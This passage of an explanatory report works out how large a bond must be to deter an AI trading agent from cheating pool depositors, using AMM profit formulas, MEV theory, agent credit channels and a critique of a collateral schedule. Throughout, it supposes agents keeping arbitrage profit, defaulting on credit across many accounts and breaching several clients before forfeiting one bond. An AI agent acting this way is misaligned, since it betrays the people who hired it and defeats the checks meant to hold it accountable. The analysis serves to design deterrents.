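Suppose the depositors in a trading pool hire an agent to keep the pool's price in line with the price in the wider market. The agent promises to trade whenever the two prices differ and to pass the profit on to the depositors. It breaks the agreement if it keeps the profit.

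The pool holds 1,000 ETH and $2,000,000, so its price is $2,000 per ETH. It works like the Uniswap pools in the bZx attacks, where every trade leaves the product of the two amounts unchanged. Elsewhere ETH sells for $2,200, in a market so deep that the agent's sales don't move the price. There are no trading fees. An agent that pays K dollars into the pool receives 1,000K/(2,000,000 + K) ETH, so its profit is

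2,200 × 1,000K/(2,000,000 + K) − K.

With $5,000 the agent gets 2.494 ETH, sells it for $5,486 and makes $486. The table gives the profit for other amounts, along with the bond needed if a checker catches half of such breaches.

| Money the agent can use | Largest profit | Bond at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $99 | $199 |
| $5,000 | $486 | $973 |
| $20,000 | $1,782 | $3,564 |
| $50,000 | $3,659 | $7,317 |
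| $97,618 or more | $4,765 | $9,529 |

The first dollar earns 10 cents, and each further dollar earns less because the agent's own purchase raises the pool's price. Once the agent has put in $97,618, that price reaches $2,200 and spending more adds no profit. An agent that put in $200,000 would make no profit. For a pool with x ETH and y dollars, and a market price P above the pool's price, the agent makes the most by paying in √(Pxy) − y, for a profit of (√(Px) − √y)².

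With access to credit, an agent that owns $5,000 needs a bond of $9,529 instead of $973, which is nearly twice what it owns. A flash loan of $92,618 would supply the missing money for about $46 at Aave's standard fee. That works only if the deep market is on the same blockchain, so that the purchase and the sale fit in one transaction. If the agent has to sell the ETH on a centralised exchange, it can't repay the flash loan in time, and each trade is limited to the agent's own money.

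Without credit, the agent could still buy $5,000 of ETH, sell it, put the proceeds back into the pool and repeat, making the whole $4,765 after 13 rounds. This is slower than trading with credit, but the delay matters only if someone else corrects the price first. The $486 estimate is therefore sensible in a market with many rival traders but too low in one with few.

### Extractable value when the attacker has enough money

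Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the most an attacker can gain from a given blockchain state by submitting and ordering transactions. It plays much the same role as G. MEV seems to depend on who the attacker is and what it owns, but Bartoletti and Zunino (2023), in *A theoretical basis for MEV*, define a version that depends on neither.

They start from the gain of a particular group of accounts, which is the change in the value of its tokens at fixed prices. The group's extractable value is its largest possible gain from any sequence of transactions it can produce, either with its own keys or by reusing data from transactions that are waiting to enter a block. The universal version is then

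MEV(S, X) = min over 𝓑, then max over 𝓐 and S′, of MEV of 𝓐 in (S′, X).

Here S is the state of the blockchain and X is the set of waiting transactions. The minimum runs over every set of accounts 𝓑 that leaves out only finitely many accounts. This removes any account with special rights but still lets the attacker use unlimited new accounts. The attacker then picks its accounts 𝓐 from 𝓑, along with a state S′ in which the tokens in all users' wallets are redistributed in whatever way suits the attacker best.

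Two small contracts show why both operations are there. One pays its balance only to a named account, Alice. Strangers can't take the money, so the universal value is zero. The other pays anyone except Alice in return for one token. A ban on one name doesn't stop an attacker with other names, and a redistribution gives it the token it needs, so the universal value is the whole balance. (Some earlier definitions took the minimum over all accounts, including those too poor to attack, and so declared this contract safe.)

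For a bonded agent, the universal value can be too low, because the agent often has access that a stranger lacks. For example, if an owner on Aave has approved the agent to borrow 500 USDC, the agent can borrow that full amount, which a stranger couldn't do. The estimate has to start from the agent's actual accounts and permissions, and assume plenty of money only for the rest.

Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino (2026), in *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions*, allow this, because the analyst chooses which accounts are the attacker's. Their definition for wealthy adversaries is

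MEV^∞(Γ, 𝓒) = max over W of MEV(W | Γ, 𝓒),

where Γ is the set of contracts on the blockchain and their contents, 𝓒 is the set of victim contracts, and W is what users hold in their wallets. In the 2023 version the attacker can use only tokens that already sit in somebody's wallet. Here its wallet can be as large as the attack requires.

They prove that extra wealth never reduces the damage an attacker can do, and that beyond some level, more wealth doesn't increase the damage. The proof requires that contracts cannot read users' token balances. Otherwise a contract could refuse to pay anyone who holds more than 100 tokens. They also prove that the damage cannot exceed the value of the tokens in the victim contracts.

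That last result is why the agent's wealth limits what it can take only when money is short. Otherwise, the only limit is how much can be taken from the victim.

Attacks vary greatly in how close they get to that ceiling. Bartoletti and colleagues describe an option contract that holds 10 ETH and pays it to the buyer if a token's price reaches 2 ETH. The contract reads the price from a pool with 600 ETH and 600 tokens. An attacker buys the option for 1 ETH and pays 300 ETH into the pool, which raises the price to 2.25 ETH. The attacker then collects the 10 ETH and sells the tokens back to the pool for 300 ETH. The contract loses everything it held, and the attacker gains 9 ETH after paying for the option. With less than about 250 ETH of capital, the attacker can't raise the price to 2 ETH and gains nothing, so G jumps from 0 to 9 ETH at that point.

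The pool that sells ETH too cheaply holds assets worth $4.2 million at market prices, but an attacker can take at most $4,765 from it this way, however much money they use. A bond sized to the pool's holdings would be about 880 times too large. The value a victim contract holds is a safe upper limit on the attacker's gain, but it is a good estimate only when the flaw lets the attacker empty the contract.

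### The victim's loss and the agent's gain

MEV^∞ measures what the victim contracts lose, whether or not the attacker ends up with it. Bartoletti and colleagues chose this measure to include attackers who want to do damage without making a profit. In one of their examples, three kinds of token are each worth $1. The attacker swaps three tokens for two in one pool, then swaps those two for three in another pool. The second pool loses $1, the first gains $1, and the attacker still has $3.

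A bond for deterrence should depend on the gain, which is zero here, and a bond for compensation on the loss.

Counting too few victims causes the opposite error. In another example, the attacker starts with nothing, calls three contracts in turn and ends up with tokens worth $100. The last contract has lost only $99, because it received a token in exchange, and the last two together have lost $95. The total loss is $100 only when all three are counted. The ceiling has to cover every contract the breach can reach, including those that only supply money or tokens for the next step.

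### The channels side by side

The table sets out the forms of credit from the earlier sections. "Default" means that the agent keeps the money.

| Channel | Identity check | Ceiling | Duration | Who loses first | How it raises the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash loan | None | Tokens in the lenders' pools | One transaction | The other side of the breach | Working capital |
| Aave loan on the agent's own collateral | None in the protocol | Leverage of 1/(1 − LTV), within the pool's caps | Until repaid or liquidated | The agent, then users who insure the pool | Leverage |
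| Aave loan on someone else's deposit | None in the protocol, but the owner picks the agent | The approved amount, up to the owner's borrowing power | Until repaid or liquidated | The owner of the deposit | Default, working capital |
| Perpetual future on Hyperliquid | None, apart from limits by country | Maximum leverage times margin, market depth, open interest | Until closed or liquidated | The agent, then the insurance fund and winning traders | Leverage |
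| x402 payment | None needed to sign a payment | Usually the price of one request | Seconds | The seller | Default |
| ClawCredit | Invitation and a review of the agent's code | Credit limit times number of accounts, both unpublished | Unpublished | Presumably t54 | Default, working capital if turned into cash |
| Operator's card, margin or cloud account | The operator | Card limit, deposit plus margin, or quota times hours | Hours to a month | The operator | Default, leverage with margin |
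| Bank of Bots loan | The operator | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Default, working capital |
| Exploit tests | None | The starting balance, such as a million ETH | The length of the test | Nobody, as the funds are simulated | Working capital |

Flash lenders check no one's identity and offer the most money. Lenders whose money an agent could take without repaying either lend little or, as with cards, have checked the identity of a person who owes the debt. An identity check therefore mostly affects who ends up paying, and whoever sets the bond can learn very little from it about how much credit an agent can reach.

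The next table adds some of these channels to the pool agent with $5,000 of its own. The figures exclude fees and apply only if the agent can turn each credit line into cash before it trades.

| Credit added | Money used in the trade | Profit from the pool | Credit it keeps | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $486 | $0 | $486 |
| One ClawCredit account with a $320 limit | $5,320 | $516 | $320 | $836 |
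| 500 USDC of delegated Aave credit | $5,500 | $533 | $500 | $1,033 |
| Flash loan | $97,618 | $4,765 | $0 | $4,765 |
| Operator's card with $15,000 available | $20,000 | $1,782 | $15,000 | $16,782 |
| Flash loan and card | $97,618 | $4,765 | $15,000 | $19,765 |

For credit that the agent can keep, the size of the line is a decent estimate of what it adds. The $320 line adds $350, of which $320 is the credit itself and $30 is extra profit from the pool. With a flash loan, the size of the line hardly matters. The agent would still make $4,765 if the lender offered $10 million instead of $100,000.

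An ordinary Aave loan adds nothing in this case, because it provides less cash than selling the collateral. A perpetual future doesn't help either, because the pool has to receive real dollars. Both are useful mainly for betting on a price.

### Does unlimited capital overstate the gain?

One objection to the wealthy-adversary assumption is that it gives the attacker more time than a flash loan allows. Bartoletti and colleagues present it as a way to model flash loans, but their attacker can send any number of transactions and keeps its money throughout. It could hold a price at the wrong level for half an hour to shift a time-weighted average, which an agent with flash loans could not do because it must repay them in the same transaction. The option attack does work with flash loans, because a contract can buy the option, move the price, collect and trade back in one transaction. For a breach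 that takes longer, K should include only money the agent can hold for that long.

By contrast, the 2023 definition can understate the gain because it covers only a single block. Bartoletti and Zunino point out that a harmless action in one block might let an attacker profit in a later one. They also explain why taking the best outcome over all possible futures would be a poor remedy. In a game where the attacker has to guess whether a secret number is odd or even, the best future is always the one in which it guesses right. If the game is free to enter and a correct guess pays $1,000, that method counts a gain of $1,000, but the average gain, which the deterrence condition requires, is $500.

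Competition is another reason to expect a smaller gain. Anyone can trade with the pool, so other bots will want the same $4,765, and they can offer part of it to the block's builder in return for going first. Bartoletti and Zunino exclude transaction fees from their definition, although they note that fees may be high in the private channels many attackers use. If the agent had to bid 90% of the profit, it would keep $476 and a bond of about $953 would deter it, but the depositors would still lose $4,765. This discount applies only to opportunities that everyone can see. An agent that trades on its client's confidential order has no rivals until the order becomes visible.

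The agent then has to sell what it takes. Both definitions value tokens at a fixed price, but selling many tokens lowers the price. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 tokens priced at $10, and the only market is a pool of 100,000 tokens and $1 million. At that price the tokens are worth $1 million, but selling them all brings in $500,000. Turning the proceeds into bank money may also involve an exchange that checks identity. With stablecoins the agent should lose almost none of the value, especially if it only wants to pay for services that accept them.

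Limited skill is the weakest of these reasons to lower the estimate. Both definitions assume an attacker that always finds the best sequence of transactions. The agents in the exploit tests often failed to find it, but a bond may have to remain adequate for a year, and a better model could arrive well before then.

### What the ceiling leaves out

The amount held in a victim's contracts limits only what an agent can take from those contracts. An agent that destroys a firm's records takes no tokens, so the extractable value is zero, even if a short position earns the agent the $225,000 in the earlier example.

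Repeated default is similar. In the ClawCredit example, an analysis of one account at one moment would give a gain of $298, but 100 accounts yielded $29,800.

Another omission is that an agent can lose its bond only once. Suppose the pool agent works for the depositors of two identical pools and has posted a single bond of $9,529. If it cheats one pool, it expects to break even. If it cheats both, it gains $9,529, and with independent checks the chance of being caught at least once is 75%. The expected penalty is then about $7,147, so the agent comes out about $2,380 ahead. Deterring both breaches requires a bond of $12,706, or $19,058 if a single check would reveal either both breaches or neither. Similarly, an agent that has decided to abandon its name has reason to use up every credit line first, because it can lose the name only once.

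For somebody setting a bond, these omissions look more dangerous than the overstatement, because a bond that is too small may not deter the breach at all. If the true gain were $486 and the bond were $9,529, the operator would have $8,556 more tied up than necessary. At 5% a year that costs $428, which is a burden for a small operator and may keep honest agents out of the market. The discount for competition or for cashing out is still worth making for each breach where there is evidence for it.

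### The collateral schedule in "Quantifying Trust"

Proposals for agent collateral tend to start from something easier to measure than the largest gain. *Quantifying Trust*, two of whose authors work at t54, the company behind ClawCredit, contains a formula for how much an agent should post before it handles a client's money. The researchers use it in a simulation, not as a recommended price list. With M for the client's money and q for the estimated chance that the job fails, the collateral is

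D = M / (1 + exp(−s(q − m))).

The curve is S-shaped. At q = m the agent posts half of M, and s sets how sharply the demand rises around that point. An underwriter, who insures the client for a premium, derives its estimate q from the true chance of failure and its own rates of false alarms and missed risks.

Of the values tested, m = 0.20 and s = 10 cut users' losses the most, by 44%. On a job with $5,000 of the client's money, these settings require the following collateral.

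| Estimated chance of failure | Collateral |
|---|---|
| 5% | $912 |
| 15% | $1,888 |
| 40% | $4,404 |

The formula doesn't include what the agent could gain by cheating or what it could borrow. The collateral also can't exceed the client's money, so if the client had supplied the pool agent's $5,000, the schedule could never require the $9,529 needed to protect the pool's depositors. The schedule by itself doesn't deter theft of the $5,000 either. An agent rated at 5% could take the money, forfeit $912 and be $4,088 ahead. In a smaller example in the paper, the agent exchanges $10 for a client, posts $1 of collateral and earns a $2 fee. If it keeps the $10, it forfeits the collateral and is $9 ahead.

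The scheme is mainly meant to make the client whole. The underwriter covers what the collateral doesn't, so the client in the $5,000 job would get the money back and the underwriter would bear the $4,088 loss. For a 5% risk, the premium would be about $204 before the underwriter's margin. The underwriter would do well on those terms if failures are accidents that happen one time in twenty, but would lose heavily if the agent can choose when to fail.

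The simulation can't show which of these is closer to the truth, because its agents don't make decisions. Each of the 5,000 jobs fails at random with a set probability, 15% on average, regardless of how much collateral the agent has posted. Collateral prevents some failures only because agents may refuse to post it, and the job may then not go ahead. The researchers assume that 90% of agents would post a negligible amount and 10% would post the full sum.

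With no margin in the premium, an underwriter that judged every risk correctly ended the simulation with a loss of 1,412, while one that missed every real risk and raised no false alarms lost 67,483. An underwriter that judges an agent by its record and ignores its access to credit could also miss real risks, because the record is weak evidence of how the agent would act when tempted by a much larger gain.

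The schedule and the deterrence condition can be combined by setting the collateral at the larger of D, which covers accidents, and the largest gain divided by p, which covers deliberate breaches. Many small agents will not be able to afford the second amount.

### An order of steps for an estimate

1. Write down what the agent has promised and what it would earn by keeping the promise. List the ways it could break it, including harm that brings no direct profit.
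2. For each breach, establish whether the money has to stay in place for one transaction, for hours or for longer, and whether it has to leave the blockchain.
3. Work out G(K) for the breach. Find the peak and the capital at which it occurs. If that is too hard, use the value of everything in the contracts that the breach can reach.
4. Add up the money the agent could use for that length of time. Count approved amounts and maximum leverage in full, and trust only limits that something outside the agent enforces.
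5. Add the credit that the agent could keep, across all the accounts it could plausibly open, and the profit from any short position. Add together breaches that the agent could commit before it loses the bond.
6. Subtract costs that the agent can't avoid, such as fees and the fall in price when it sells. Subtract for competition only if others can see the same opportunity, and nothing for lack of skill.
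7. Divide by p. Where p differs between breaches, do this for each of them and for the combinations. Take the largest result.
8. Compare the bond with what the agent or its operator can post. If they can't post it, reduce the gain. In the pool example, the depositors could have the agent correct the price whenever the gap reaches 1% instead of 10%. The most it could take from one correction would fall from $4,765 to about $50, and the bond to about $100, as long as a checker reviews each correction before the next.
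9. Repeat the calculation when deposits, caps or loan fees change, or when the agent gets a new account or a new permission.
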